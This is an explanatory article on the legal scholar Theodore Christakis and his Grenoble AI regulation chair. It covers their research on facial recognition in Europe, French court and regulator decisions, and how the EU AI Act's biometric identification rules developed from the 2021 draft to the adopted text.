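# Theodore Christakis on the EU AI Act, facial recognition and European digital sovereignty

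## Theodore Christakis, the Grenoble chair and the laws they study

Theodore Christakis is a professor of international, European and digital law at Université Grenoble Alpes, in south-eastern France. He directs a research chair there on the regulation of artificial intelligence, which is a funded programme with a head, a staff and an end date. The chair publishes its work on AI-Regulation.com. Christakis and his co-authors write mainly about facial recognition in public places, the AI Act (the EU's general law on artificial intelligence) and "digital sovereignty". That phrase can mean Europe's power to regulate the digital world or its ability to act there without undue dependence on others. Governments, companies, regulators and campaigners disagree about all of this, and Christakis has advised some of them.

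### From the use of force to data

For most of his career Christakis wrote about war and statehood. He has directed CESICE, the Grenoble centre for international security studies. Its list of his publications starts with a 1996 book on the UN Security Council and the Yugoslav crisis, then covers genocide, secession, self-defence, the French intervention in Mali and Crimea. He became a professor at Grenoble in 2002, after three years as a lecturer at Université Paris I.

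Christakis turned to digital law around 2017, starting with cybersecurity. That year he and Karine Bannelier, a Grenoble international lawyer who has co-written much of his later work, published a book on how states and private companies may respond to cyberattacks. In December he wrote a legal opinion on the Microsoft Ireland case, which concerned whether an American warrant could reach emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. The case raised an old question in international law about how far one state's power extends into another's territory. He then worked on the CLOUD Act, the 2018 American statute on access to data held abroad, the EU's plans for cross-border electronic evidence, and *Schrems II*, the 2020 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice struck down the main arrangement for sending personal data to the United States.

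Facial recognition appears on the list in December 2019, with an interview whose French title translates roughly as "Texts already clearly govern facial recognition; let's apply them!" Much of the later work expands on that claim.

### Public posts, past and present

In May 2018 the French Prime Minister named Christakis and 29 others as unpaid members of the National Digital Council (CNNum), an advisory body (CNNum, 2018). He led a standing group on digital technology and human security and, with the jurist Annie Blandin, the group on online hate, according to CNNum's activity report for that year. CNNum was among the first institutions to warn that a French bill against online hate threatened fundamental freedoms, and in June 2020 the Constitutional Council struck down several of the bill's provisions. The government renewed CNNum's membership in February 2021. By May 2022 Christakis described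 his membership in the past tense in the biographies that open *Mapping the Use of Facial Recognition in Public Spaces in Europe* (2022), by Christakis, Bannelier and colleagues.

He also sat on the national pilot committee on digital ethics from its first months. The committee began work in December 2019 at the Prime Minister's initiative, and its own record, CNPEN (2022), lists him as a member for the period to July 2020. He was still serving in May 2022. A permanent committee has since replaced it, and Christakis is not among the twenty members listed in the Journal officiel's *Décret du 4 septembre 2025 portant nomination au Comité consultatif national d’éthique* (2025).

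The UK government (2022) launched an International Data Transfers Expert Council in January 2022, with Christakis among its twenty members. The council published one report, in November 2023, and the government closed it on 18 March 2025, according to the UK government's *International Data Transfers Expert Council (closed)*. Some biographies are out of date, including the Future of Privacy Forum's *Theodore Christakis*, which still lists the French committee and the British council as current posts. The same profile lists his work as an expert for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, on its December 2022 declaration about government access to personal data that companies hold.

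Christakis currently holds the professorship and chair at Grenoble, sits on the board of the Future of Privacy Forum, and is European research director of the Cross-Border Data Forum, which studies access to data across borders.

### The chair and its website

The chair grew out of a French government programme to build a few large AI research centres. After a call in autumn 2018, an international panel chose four, in Paris, Grenoble, Nice and Toulouse. Each draws on its host institution, industrial partners and the state through ANR, the national research agency. Grenoble's is the Multidisciplinary Institute in Artificial Intelligence (MIAI Grenoble Alpes), which dates Christakis's chair, "Legal and regulatory implications of artificial intelligence", from September 2019 to December 2024.

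AI-Regulation.com opened on 25 February 2020, six days after the European Commission published a White Paper on AI. The launch editorial, *You Say You Want AI Regulation?* (Christakis and Bannelier, 2020), responded to the White Paper. A leaked draft had floated a ban of three to five years on facial recognition in public spaces, but the final version dropped it. Christakis and Bannelier acknowledged that supporters of a moratorium would be disappointed, but thought the Commission's caution could be "seen in a positive light" and argued for regulating sector by sector, according to risk. They gave the chair's mission as research on "whether and how AI regulation can support sustainable and ethical innovation", which from the outset was a middle position in favour of rules that allow innovation to continue.

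The site carries long articles, reports, short notes and news in eight areas, including facial recognition, chatbots, health, vehicles and national security. Its first pieces included a method for assessing the impact of facial recognition systems, by the computer scientists Claude Castelluccia and Daniel Le Métayer, and a study of Nice's "Safe City" project by Camille Dubedout. In 2026 it was publishing explainers on the EU's new system for sharing health data and an argument about semiconductor procurement.

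Bannelier is deputy director, and Castelluccia, a research director at the French computing institute Inria, is scientific director. *What Is AI-Regulation?*, the chair's account of itself, lists four fellows: Theodoros Karathanasis, who works on European law and cybersecurity; Cornelia Kutterer, a lawyer who spent fifteen years at Microsoft; Pankaj Raj, a doctoral candidate working on health data; and Shadée Pinto, who studies police and military uses of AI.

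A successor chair, "Responsible AI: Design, Regulation and Conformity", runs from June 2025 to September 2029. Christakis shares it with Héber Arcolezi, an Inria researcher on privacy and fairness in machine learning. MIAI Cluster describes it as a merger of Arcolezi's technical project with the older legal chair. One of its aims is to turn the data protection rules and the AI Act into usable compliance tools.

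### Money, partners and independence

Much of MIAI's funding is public. Université Grenoble Alpes puts the institute's total budget since 2019 at €212 million, from state grants, industrial partners and academic institutions. Fifty companies committed themselves at the start, and MIAI Cluster's *Innovation* (2023) lists Facebook, Google and IBM among them. Those companies back the whole institute, which has dozens of chairs in fields as different as sleep health and robotics, so their support does not show that any of them paid for the legal research.

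The Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank that technology companies help fund, supported MAPFRE, the chair's project mapping facial recognition in European public spaces. Christakis was then a senior fellow at the Forum and has since joined its board. Christakis and colleagues disclose the support and state that the report's views are their own and do not necessarily reflect those of the Forum, MIAI or any other partner. They also disclose that Castelluccia became a member of the CNIL, the French data protection authority, in August 2021, and state that the project had begun before then and that he carried out the work independently of the CNIL.

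The other tie is with Microsoft. In his September 2018 declaration of interests, which CNNum published, Christakis reported consulting as an independent expert for Microsoft and the consultancy CEIS between November 2017 and June 2018, on the Microsoft Ireland case and the laws that followed it. On 26 April 2021, five days after the Commission proposed the AI Act, the chair and Microsoft held an invitation-only workshop on facial recognition. *Facial Recognition in the Draft European AI Regulation*, the chair's published account, names thirty participants, including five from the Commission, four from Microsoft (among them Kutterer, who later joined the chair), four from Europol and the Belgian police, and one from AlgorithmWatch, a campaigning research group. The organisers also invited NGOs from Reclaim Your Face, the campaign for a ban on biometric mass surveillance, but they could not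 attend. The discussion was under Chatham House rules, so the account reports arguments without saying who made them. It shows well how officials understood the draft that week, but it is a poor guide to the case for a total ban.

Karlin Lillington, a columnist at the *Irish Times*, complained that only one of the British council's twenty members came from a fully independent privacy group without major corporate donors. In *Latest instalment in Brexit saga?*, Lillington noted how keen ministers were to advertise the members from Google, Mastercard and Microsoft. Lillington was criticising the government's selection rather than Christakis. Still, the complaint is fair to keep in mind with expert groups of this kind, since their membership affects which problems they take up. It matters less for a claim about what an article of law provides, because anyone can read the article.

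### The three laws

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018 to most uses of personal data outside policing. Article 9 prohibits, in principle, processing biometric data to identify people, with exceptions such as explicit consent, subject to necessity and proportionality. The article does not cover an ordinary photograph of a face, which becomes biometric data when software applies "specific technical processing" to it, such as turning the face into a numerical template that a machine can match.

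The Law Enforcement Directive applies instead to police and prosecutors. It works through national legislation, so its effect depends partly on each country. Article 10 permits biometric processing only where "strictly necessary", with appropriate safeguards and, as a rule, a basis in EU or national law. That basis must be clear, precise and foreseeable to the people it affects, but it need not be an act of parliament.

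Independent national data protection authorities enforce both laws, and they meet in the European Data Protection Board to agree on common interpretations. Courts can overrule them. People already disputed before the AI Act whether this system was enough for facial recognition. In a 2019 interview, Christakis called for applying the existing rules. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2021) reported that various actors doubted those rules were effective, and that legal uncertainty would remain even if courts read them broadly.

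The AI Act, proposed in April 2021 and adopted in 2024, comes from a different tradition, that of product safety. As Christakis and Bannelier pointed out about the White Paper, the Commission borrowed the idea of testing before sale from the rules for goods like cars and chemicals. The White Paper had sorted AI into high-risk and everything else. The Commission's 2021 proposal had four levels:

- Unacceptable risk, which the law bans. An example is social scoring of citizens by public authorities.
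- High risk, where the provider must meet strict requirements before selling the system. Software that sorts job applicants' CVs belongs here.
- Limited risk, which brings a duty of transparency: a chatbot's users should know they are talking to a machine.
- Minimal risk, with no new obligations, as for a spam filter.

The risk levels apply to uses more than to technologies, so facial recognition can fall under more than one. The draft treated all remote biometric identification (picking people out at a distance by comparing them with a reference database) as high-risk. Providers would have to ensure good data, keep logs, allow human oversight and, in most cases, submit to an outside assessment. The draft also banned live identification by police in publicly accessible places, with three exceptions. A police force relying on an exception would need a national law permitting it and prior authorisation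 from a judge or an independent authority. The adopted Act keeps this basic design but changes the conditions.

The laws also overlap. The draft AI Act did not ban supermarkets from scanning shoppers' faces to catch known thieves, though the system's supplier would have to meet the high-risk requirements. Whether the shop may scan faces at all depends on the GDPR. Detectives who run a still from a burglary through a database are subject to the Law Enforcement Directive, and their software must also satisfy the AI Act. Live police scanning of a protest is subject to the AI Act's ban. An airport gate that checks a traveller against their own passport photo performs face verification, which does not count as remote identification, but data protection law still covers it.

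National market surveillance authorities enforce most of the AI Act, while the Commission supervises general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. Two regulators can oversee the same camera system, one concerned with the product and the other with the people it films.

Christakis and his co-authors have studied these laws using three methods, which support different kinds of claims. For MAPFRE, a set of case studies, the team planned six reports and a detailed analysis of 25 deployments, using operators' documents, regulators' opinions and court judgments. These can establish what a system did and how an authority ruled on it, but 25 selected cases can't show how common a practice is. Close reading of the AI Act can show what the wording permits and what it doesn't address, but the interpretation remains open to dispute until a court rules, and interpretations of the 2021 draft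 can become outdated when legislators change the text. Policy analysis, as in Christakis's 2020 study of digital sovereignty, can expose conflicts between legal obligations and set out what a policy would cost. It also depends on forecasts and on how much dependence on foreign technology one is willing to accept, which legal research can't settle.

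## Facial recognition in use: the European case studies and the French experience

Work on MAPFRE began in June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the AI Act, and MAPFRE covers events up to April 2022. Christakis and colleagues thought Europe was arguing about new rules for facial recognition without having looked properly at the existing ones, so they studied how regulators and courts had applied the GDPR and the Law Enforcement Directive to actual systems. They also thought journalists, activists and politicians often confused matters by treating facial recognition as a single thing.

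The team asked the same questions about each of its 25 cases. Some were factual, such as who ran the system, which database it used and whether it was only a trial. Others concerned rights, covering the legal basis, necessity and proportionality, data handling and the risk of bias. The rest concerned safeguards, including whether the operator had assessed the impact beforehand and measured the results afterwards.

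The team chose cases for their importance, their value for comparing countries, and the availability of documents such as a regulator's opinion or a court judgment. The last criterion suits a study of how authorities reason, but it favours systems that somebody had already reviewed or challenged. The team included the UK because its data protection law still resembled the EU's and its police had used live facial recognition for years. In the EU, the team found something close to a de facto moratorium on police use of live facial recognition.

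Christakis and colleagues published Parts 1 to 3 of MAPFRE, on definitions, classification and access control, in May 2022. The other three parts, which were to cover criminal investigations, live scanning of crowds and face analysis, do not appear to have followed, and neither does a closing volume on the 25 cases. The published work therefore deals mainly with access control and leaves out the uses people argue about most.

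### Sorting the systems

Facial recognition software measures how similar one face's numerical template is to those of other faces. Christakis and colleagues classify systems by how many faces are on each side of the comparison. In their notation, N means everyone present in a place and M means the people in a database.

- Verification (1-1) compares one captured face with one reference image. At PARAFE, the automated gates at French borders, a camera compares each traveller with the photograph in their own passport.
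- A search for one person (1-M) compares one captured face with many stored ones. French investigators do this when they run a suspect's picture through TAJ, a national police file on past criminal cases.
- Large-scale matching (N-M) captures everyone present and compares them all with a watchlist, as London's Metropolitan Police did in the street.
- Tracking (N-1) also captures everyone, but looks for one person as they move between cameras. A trial proposed for the Nice Carnival is the French example.
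- Face analysis matches no faces. It infers something about a person, such as age, mood or whether they are wearing a mask. Datakalab, a French start-up, offered mask detection to the Paris transport operator and the city of Cannes during the pandemic.

An operator can often reach the same goal in more than one way. An airport, for example, can admit passengers by checking each face against a passport or by searching for it in a database of enrolled travellers. The second method requires storing faces centrally.

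The table leaves out whether a search is done live or later, a distinction central to the AI Act's police rules. Christakis and colleagues thought scale often mattered more. In their view, a crowd scan is still large-scale even if the software instantly deletes the data of everyone who doesn't match, because it has already made a template of every passer-by.

Classifying facial recognition by the number of faces compared can hide differences between uses. A detective who searches TAJ with a still from a burglary and an officer who searches it with the face of someone stopped in the street are both doing a 1-M search. The authors say, though, that purpose and operating conditions affect the risk, and that the table is not exhaustive.

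Christakis and colleagues also criticised earlier studies for mixing technologies. A 2020 study by EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, covered facial recognition alongside fingerprints in identity cards and Pegasus spyware. Two studies for the Greens in the European Parliament included quarantine apps, ordinary video surveillance and passports. The criticism is fairly mild, since they accept that the mixture follows from the studies' subject, "biometric mass surveillance". The first Greens study also separates verification from identification and live searches from later ones, so its broad scope did not come from overlooking these distinctions.

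EDRi's *Remote biometric identification* (2023) argues that such surveillance removes people's anonymity, interferes with their enjoyment of public spaces and turns their faces and bodies against them. Someone who stays away from a demonstration because of the cameras may not care whether the software reads faces or gaits. MAPFRE's distinctions are better for deciding whether to permit a particular gate, but less helpful for judging the combined effect of many permitted systems.

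### When a face becomes biometric data

Turning a photograph of a face into a template produces biometric data, but that alone brings no extra protection under the GDPR or the Law Enforcement Directive. The strict rules apply only when someone processes the template to identify a person.

Christakis and colleagues called the legal definition of biometric data confusing, with good reason. It gives "facial images" as an example, though most facial images fall outside it. A raw photograph also usually contains more information than the template made from it. Citing the legal scholar Els Kindt, they note that authorities can therefore build a large collection of face photographs under the ordinary rules, even though later searches depend on it.

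Face analysis can fall outside the definition of biometric data. The CNIL accepted that Datakalab's software made no templates and could not identify anyone, so it did not process biometric data. The software still processed personal data, so its operators needed a legal basis.

This was a problem for the draft AI Act, which defined emotion recognition by reference to biometric data. A system that inferred people's moods but could not identify them might have fallen outside the rules. In April 2022 the European Parliament's two lead negotiators proposed a new category, "biometrics-based data", for signals such as facial expressions, voice or gait, whether or not they identify anyone. The French presidency of the Council instead proposed deleting the identification requirement from the Act's definition of biometric data.

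Christakis and colleagues expected the new term "biometrics-based data" to add confusion because it was so close to "biometric data", and they found it difficult to imagine the AI Act and the GDPR defining "biometric data" differently. The adopted AI Act no longer uses the new term, but it does define "biometric data" more broadly than the GDPR, because it drops the GDPR's requirement of identification.

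### Schools, stadiums and airports

Part 3 examines seven systems that let people pass a checkpoint or pay for something:

- the PARAFE border gates
- two high schools in Provence-Alpes-Côte d'Azur, in southern France
- school canteens in North Ayrshire, Scotland
- the football stadium at Molenbeek, in Brussels
- MONA, a boarding system on trial at Lyon airport
- trials by Aena, the Spanish airport operator
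- Star Alliance's system for frequent flyers at German and Austrian airports

PARAFE has a basis in French law, while the other six relied on consent. PARAFE is also optional for travellers, but Christakis and colleagues point out that the government could in theory change the rules to make it compulsory.

The schools case shows the limits of consent. In December 2018 the region decided to test facial recognition at the entrances of the two schools. Pupils, or the parents of minors, would sign a form, and anyone could refuse. The CNIL objected in October 2019, and the Administrative Court of Marseille ruled against the region on 27 February 2020. The court held that a signed form did not guarantee free consent, because the schools had authority over the pupils. It also found that the region had not shown why badges, possibly with ordinary cameras, would be inadequate. Christian Estrosi, the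 mayor of Nice and a supporter of the project, had called the CNIL "a State within the State".

Sweden's regulator also rejected pupils' consent and fined a municipality 200,000 kronor for recording attendance by facial recognition. North Ayrshire council said that 97% of children or parents had agreed to its use in school canteens. The British regulator did not publicly dispute that consent but asked whether the canteens could use a less intrusive method, and the council ended the scheme. This objection is harder for an operator to answer than one about consent, because a better consent form would not resolve it.

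Consent is also invalid if refusing is impractical, so the operator must offer another way through without extra cost or serious inconvenience. At Molenbeek, season-ticket holders could show their tickets at a different gate. Christakis and colleagues knew of no case in which an authority had stopped an access system in a public space because it lacked an alternative, but they saw a risk that operators would neglect checks by staff because machines are cheaper.

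Courts may be easier to satisfy than regulators on whether people have a real alternative to facial recognition. The CNIL thought ALICEM, a French digital identity app the state later abandoned, offered no equivalent alternative to its face scan. In November 2020 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, disagreed, because people could connect to the service without facial recognition.

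Facial recognition must be necessary even when passengers consent to it, but regulators were surprisingly relaxed about this requirement at airports. Staff can check passports and boarding passes by eye, yet the CNIL accepted that something like a need for "comfort" could justify MONA if passengers consented. It refused to extend the system to the passenger lounge, where automated kiosks would do and where travellers might grow used to having their faces scanned. It is hard to find a firm principle in these decisions. If saving a few minutes at the gate counts as a need, asking whether less intrusive means would meet it won't rule out much. Christakis and colleagues note that the French and Belgian authorities had both been much stricter in their general statements.

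The CNIL was tougher on storage. MONA kept templates on a server at the airport and deleted them when the plane took off. The CNIL accepted this only because the storage was local and temporary and the project was an experiment. It told the airport that a permanent version would have to let passengers control their own biometric data. In Aena's Madrid trial, passengers could stay enrolled for a year. Star Alliance kept frequent flyers' pictures in a cloud database so they did not have to enrol before every trip.

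Christakis and colleagues called this a "risk of divergence". They were right to call it only a risk, because they found no published Spanish or German opinion to compare with the French one. Star Alliance said it had consulted the German authorities, but those authorities' views remained unknown. The team recommended that the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) issue guidance.

The Board did so in May 2024, in an opinion the French authority had requested. It found that airports could comply with the GDPR if templates stayed on passengers' own devices, or in a central database to which only the passenger held the key. It rejected central storage under the control of an airport or airline. This is close to the CNIL's position and leaves little room for the cloud system that Star Alliance described in 2022. In November 2025 the Spanish authority fined Aena about €10 million for using facial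 recognition without a valid impact assessment. The fine penalised the way Aena had introduced the technology and did not ban boarding by face in general.

MAPFRE had already identified impact assessments as a weak point. The team established that operators had carried them out in three of the seven cases: PARAFE, the French schools and MONA. It could not determine whether operators had done so in the other four, including Aena. None of the operators had published an assessment, and the team found no published evaluation of how any of the seven systems had performed.

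Part 3 therefore can't establish whether these systems were accurate or worth having. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that several boarding algorithms were at least 99.5% accurate, but it tested them in simulated conditions. The team came across no claims of bias in the seven cases, but rightly concluded little from that without independent evaluations. According to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition use in public spaces under the microscope in EAB event*, the legal scholar Catherine Jasserand similarly argued that the AI Act's impact assessments had not shown that public facial recognition was necessary or effective, or that alternatives were lacking.

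Christakis and colleagues recommend that operators publish their impact assessments, at least in outline, and test each system where it is used, comparing it with the ordinary alternative. They also ask legislators who propose to ban "biometric recognition in public spaces" to decide whether the ban should also cover passport gates.

### Police searches in the TAJ file

TAJ covers far more people than an airport trial. Lelieur (2024), in *The Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Law Enforcement in France*, reported that the file held 18 million names and 8 million face images. Article R. 40-26 of the French code of criminal procedure provides for the use of facial recognition on the file to help identify suspects.

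La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, asked the Conseil d'État to strike that article down. It argued that a search is "strictly necessary" under the Law Enforcement Directive ("absolutely necessary" in the French text) only when there is no other way to pursue the investigation. According to the group's account in Civic Space Watch's *The Council of State saves massive use of facial recognition*, police searched the file by face 375,000 times in 2019, more than 1,000 times a day. It is hard to believe that every search was a last resort.

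The court rejected the challenge in 2022. It held that facial recognition was absolutely necessary given the amount of data available to the police, and proportionate to the aim of the searches. Christakis and Alexandre Lodie, a research fellow at the chair, saw the ruling as part of a wider European trend. The Italian regulator had taken a similar view. The EDPB and the draft AI Act also seemed to accept searches for one person after a crime, as long as national law authorised them and included adequate safeguards.

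La Quadrature applied the word "necessary" to each search, while the court applied it to the tool, given how much material police have to get through. An awkward consequence of the court's approach is that the case for searching the file by machine gets stronger as the file grows. As Kindt observed, authorities can build up collections of photographs without triggering the special rules on biometric data.

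The EU's Court of Justice has ruled on an earlier step, the collection of biometric data from suspects. In a Bulgarian case in January 2023, it ruled out laws that require police to take such data from everyone accused of an intentional offence without checking that this is strictly necessary. *Comdribus*, decided in March 2026, concerned a suspect prosecuted in France for refusing to be fingerprinted and photographed. The case was about collecting data, not searching TAJ with software, so it bears only indirectly on the 2022 ruling, but any limit on routine collection also limits what police can later search.

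Police have begun to search the TAJ file from their phones. The matching tool has been available on desktop computers since 2022 and on officers' NEO smartphones since 2025, according to a gendarmerie newspaper cited in Biometric Update's *French police use of real time facial recognition comes under scrutiny*. La Quadrature accused the Interior Ministry of knowingly organising illegal surveillance and said no legislation sets out who may use the tool, when, or under what oversight. Gendarmes replied that access to TAJ is closely monitored and that they use the tool only for criminal investigations, identity checks and intelligence gathering.

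That reply concedes a lot, because an identity check need not involve a suspect. In a guide for people stopped by police, La Quadrature du Net calls face searches during such checks illegal and says they add to the racial profiling and harassment that young people in some neighbourhoods already experience. The 2022 reasoning does not easily apply to these searches, because a detective with a picture of an unknown person may have millions of images to compare it with, while an officer in the street can start by asking for a name and papers.

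### The Olympics law and the Nice ruling

Several French politicians wanted to test live facial recognition too. A member of the governing party introduced a bill for pilot projects in May 2021, and a Senate report backed three years of experiments in May 2022. But the digital minister, Cédric O, said there should be no facial recognition at the 2024 Paris Olympics, because he doubted that France could debate it calmly during a presidential election.

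Parliament chose algorithmic video surveillance instead, meaning software that detects set events in camera footage. A law of 19 May 2023 allowed it at large sporting, recreational and cultural events, as an experiment until 31 March 2025. A decree listed eight things the software could look for:

- abandoned objects
- weapons
- fires
- people on the ground after a fall
- sudden crowd movements
- overcrowding
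- vehicles going the wrong way
- people or vehicles in prohibited areas

The law excluded facial recognition and all other biometric identification.

Christakis has published little of his own about this law. MAPFRE's evidence ends a year before the law, and the project left out video analysis that does not process faces. Articles on AI-Regulation.com carry a notice attributing them to their authors alone, so a colleague's comments on French police technology do not show what Christakis thinks.

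The official evaluation committee reported in January 2025 that results were uneven. The software was fairly good at spotting intrusions into prohibited areas, less reliable with dense crowds, and poor at detecting fires, falls and abandoned objects. Parliament still voted to extend the experiment to 2027. The Constitutional Council struck down that extension in April 2025 on procedural grounds, because it was too loosely related to the transport security bill that contained it. The government then put an extension to the end of 2027 into its bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics. In 2019 the CNIL had warned that facial recognition trials should not serve to accustom people to intrusive surveillance. The attempts to extend this experiment despite its uneven results raise the same concern.

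Outside that experiment, French cities have much less freedom than some had assumed. Nice wanted software to detect vehicles parked illegally outside schools and alert the municipal police, a function it called "school entrance intrusion zone". The CNIL said current law did not permit this, and the city asked the Conseil d'État to annul the opinion.

Nice lost its case in January 2026. French law allows video surveillance of public places but does not mention algorithms that systematically analyse the images. According to the Conseil d'État's *Current legislation does not permit algorithmic processing of CCTV images*, the judges held that this omission did not amount to permission and found no other legislation authorising the system. A city therefore needs explicit legal authority to use such algorithms on its camera images, even to detect bad parking and even if the software never recognises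 a face. Nice had no written rule for its system comparable to article R. 40-26, which covers the TAJ searches.

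## How Christakis and co-authors read the AI Act

MAPFRE dealt with laws already in force. In May 2021, a month before that project began, Christakis and Mathias Becuywe, a colleague at Grenoble, published a first reading of the facial recognition rules in the Commission's draft AI Act. *Pre-Market Requirements, Prior Authorisation and Lex Specialis* appeared on the European Law Blog and drew on a workshop the chair had just held with Microsoft. A longer report on the workshop followed on the chair's website.

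Both texts mix the authors' analysis with points from unnamed participants. It matters who made each point, because some participants were Commission officials who knew what the draft was meant to do, and others were police officers with a stake in how it was interpreted.

### What the draft covered

Christakis and Becuywe asked whether the draft added anything to the Law Enforcement Directive's "strictly necessary" test. They thought it clearly did.

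The draft required checks before sale for systems that work on recordings ("post" identification) as well as live ones. Providers needed an outside assessment unless they fully followed harmonised EU standards, whereas providers of most other high-risk systems could assess their own. In 2019 a burglary suspect in Lyon unsuccessfully challenged the reliability of the software that had identified them. Under the draft, new software of that kind would need checking before anyone could sell it.

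The three exceptions to the ban on live police identification were:

- a targeted search for specific potential victims of crime, including missing children
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a terrorist attack
- finding, identifying or prosecuting a suspect in one of 32 listed offences, if the maximum sentence was at least three years

The list of offences came from the European arrest warrant. *Facial Recognition* (2021), the chart and collection of draft provisions that the chair prepared for the workshop, shows that the list was broad, covering swindling, forgery and product piracy as well as murder and terrorism.

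Christakis and Becuywe considered prior authorisation for each use the draft's most important novelty, because EU law had no such procedure, although in an emergency police could begin before requesting authorisation. They also said the draft would introduce a ban on police scanning a protest to identify the participants. The longer report, *Facial Recognition in the Draft European AI Regulation*, qualifies this by adding that the "strictly necessary" test had arguably dealt with part of the problem already.

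Workshop participants agreed that five kinds of use fell outside the ban:

- live identification by public authorities for purposes other than law enforcement, such as speeding up entry to a venue
- live identification by private companies, unless the state had given them police powers
- post identification, including by police
- live identification in places closed to the public
- face verification

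The first four still had to meet the requirements for high-risk systems, and data protection law applied to all five.

### Who decides whether to have a ban

Christakis and Becuywe's main political claim was that the Commission was trying, to a degree, to "nationalise" the argument about a ban. A member state that did nothing would keep the full ban, while one that wanted any of the exceptions would have to legislate for them. In the blog article, they present this as their "understanding" of the draft, a qualification that the workshop report omits.

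Participants said the choice was left to governments because police in several countries thought the technology could be useful, and because member states had never handed the EU their powers over national security and public order. These reasons explain the politics better than they explain the law. As Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices* notes, the restriction on police use rests on the EU's power to legislate on data protection. If that power supports a ban with three exceptions, it is hard to see why it couldn't support a ban with none, which the European Parliament voted for in 2023. France, Finland, the Czech Republic and Denmark had already told the Commission that police use could be justified under strict conditions.

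Christakis and Becuywe's other main claim was that the draft gave police no legal basis for scanning anyone. According to a recital, the new regulation was not meant to provide the legal basis that the Law Enforcement Directive requires. Police would therefore need detailed national rules even for uses that fell within the exceptions. The draft did not define "national law", which they called an oversight, so they relied on the Directive for the term's meaning.

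Leaving so much to national governments risked 27 different approaches across the EU. A leaked earlier draft would have required the authorising body to publish each planned use for comment, and a bracketed option would have let two European boards object. The Commission dropped both provisions. Participants thought the risk of divergence was limited because data protection authorities meet often and would talk to one another.

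### From the draft to the adopted Act

During the negotiations, national governments sought more exceptions. Parliament wanted no exceptions and sought to limit retrospective ("post") identification to serious crime, with prior authorisation. Article 5 of the adopted Act keeps the Commission's structure, and both of Christakis and Becuywe's claims remain true of it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes a general prohibition with three narrow exceptions that member states may use, and the final recitals again state that the Act is not a legal basis for police processing of personal data.

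The details changed more. The list of offences fell from 32 to 16, losing swindling, forgery and product piracy, and each offence must now carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. Police may use a live system only to confirm the identity of a specifically targeted person. In an emergency they must apply for authorisation within 24 hours, and if it is refused, they must stop and delete the data.

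Post identification, which the draft had regulated only as a product, now has its own rule in Article 26. Police searching for a particular suspect or convicted person must seek authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours. The rule exempts the initial identification of a potential suspect based on facts directly linked to the offence, which would seem to cover a typical search of the French TAJ file for an unknown burglar.

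EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* argues that states can use post identification only once they have updated their national laws, and that it is in effect banned until then. Article 26 requires authorisation for some searches and lets states set stricter rules, but it doesn't make use conditional on new national laws. EDRi expected the rule to apply from around mid-2026, but a later amendment moved the date to December 2027.

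In March 2025 Hungary's parliament banned Pride marches and extended police use of facial recognition to minor offences. EDRi's *Legal analysis* argues that the Hungarian laws breach the Act's ban on live identification. The Act's list of offences that can justify live identification does not include minor ones, so the dispute is about whether the Hungarian system counts as "live". The 2021 draft of the Act said that police could not avoid the rules by adding a short delay, but it did not specify how long a delay would count as short.

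Gräsberg (2026) reports in *Då införs AI-ansiktsigenkänning i realtid* that Sweden was expecting live facial recognition in Malmö by autumn 2026. The government has treated post identification as a separate matter for legislation, consulting on its use by police and customs in *Remiss av promemorian Polisens och Tullverkets användning av AI för biometrisk fjärridentifiering* (Regeringskansliet, 2025).

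McConvey (2026) reported in *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition* that Italy had switched on a live system by October 2026. That does not show Italy has the detailed law the Act requires. According to an earlier article on the legal site Verfassungsblog, Italy and the Netherlands were among the states that simply copied the Directive's general clause on biometric data into national law. The confidence expressed at the workshop that regulators would keep national practice consistent looks too optimistic.

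### One stadium, four uses

A single football match could involve most of these rules. Suppose the club uses facial recognition to check that stewards match their badges, to admit fans who have enrolled their faces instead of using tickets, and to look for banned supporters among everyone at the turnstiles. The police also want to search the crowd for a suspect in real time.

| Use | Data protection law | Status under the AI Act | Does the ban apply? |
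|---|---|---|---|
| Matching a steward to a badge | GDPR; consent is doubtful because the club is the employer | Face verification, so not remote identification | No |
| Admitting enrolled fans without tickets | GDPR; explicit consent and another way in | Probably not remote identification, because fans actively take part | No |
| Scanning everyone for banned fans | GDPR; the club needs a basis other than consent | Remote identification, with high-risk duties from December 2027 | No, unless the club acts for the police |
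| Police searching live for a suspect | Law Enforcement Directive, with Article 5 taking priority | Live remote identification for law enforcement | Yes, unless an exception, a national law and an authorisation all cover it |

The stadium isn't private just because it sells tickets. The draft's recitals said that a place can be publicly accessible even if visitors need a ticket, and mentioned cinemas and theatres. Police looking for a murder suspect may be able to rely on the third exception. They can't use it to find a man selling counterfeit shirts, because product piracy was on the draft's list of offences but isn't on the final one.

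The club's search for banned fans and the police search for a suspect may use the same cameras and scan the same faces. Only the police search falls under the ban, because the ban depends on who is searching and why. If the police wait until the next morning and search the recording, the search counts as post identification and the ban no longer applies.

### The case for a full ban

Campaigners object to these gaps. In 2021 EDRi called for a "full prohibition on all forms of biometric mass surveillance practices" in publicly accessible places, by companies as well as public authorities. Such a ban would also stop the club's search for banned fans. Amnesty International has also campaigned for a ban on facial recognition for mass surveillance.

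The objection is partly to the exceptions themselves, because a city that wants to find one missing child by live scanning must first install cameras and software that could find anybody. The Verfassungsblog article adds that the Act lets police look for people they have "targeted", a vague word that may cover people who are not formally suspects.

La Quadrature du Net's *Pourquoi nous sommes contre la reconnaissance faciale* (2026) rejects any attempt to improve the legal framework and demands an outright ban. The group republished the text in November 2026 after the justice minister, Gérald Darmanin, announced that facial recognition would be used to identify protesters in the movement then under way. Christakis and Becuywe had given scanning protests as an example of what the draft AI Act would prohibit. That prohibition does not cover police identifying protesters afterwards from recordings.

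Respondents to the Commission's 2020 consultation on its White Paper were divided. According to the workshop report, 28% supported a general ban in public spaces, and 29.2% wanted specific EU rules or guidance before anyone used such systems there. Only 6.2% thought no further rules were needed.

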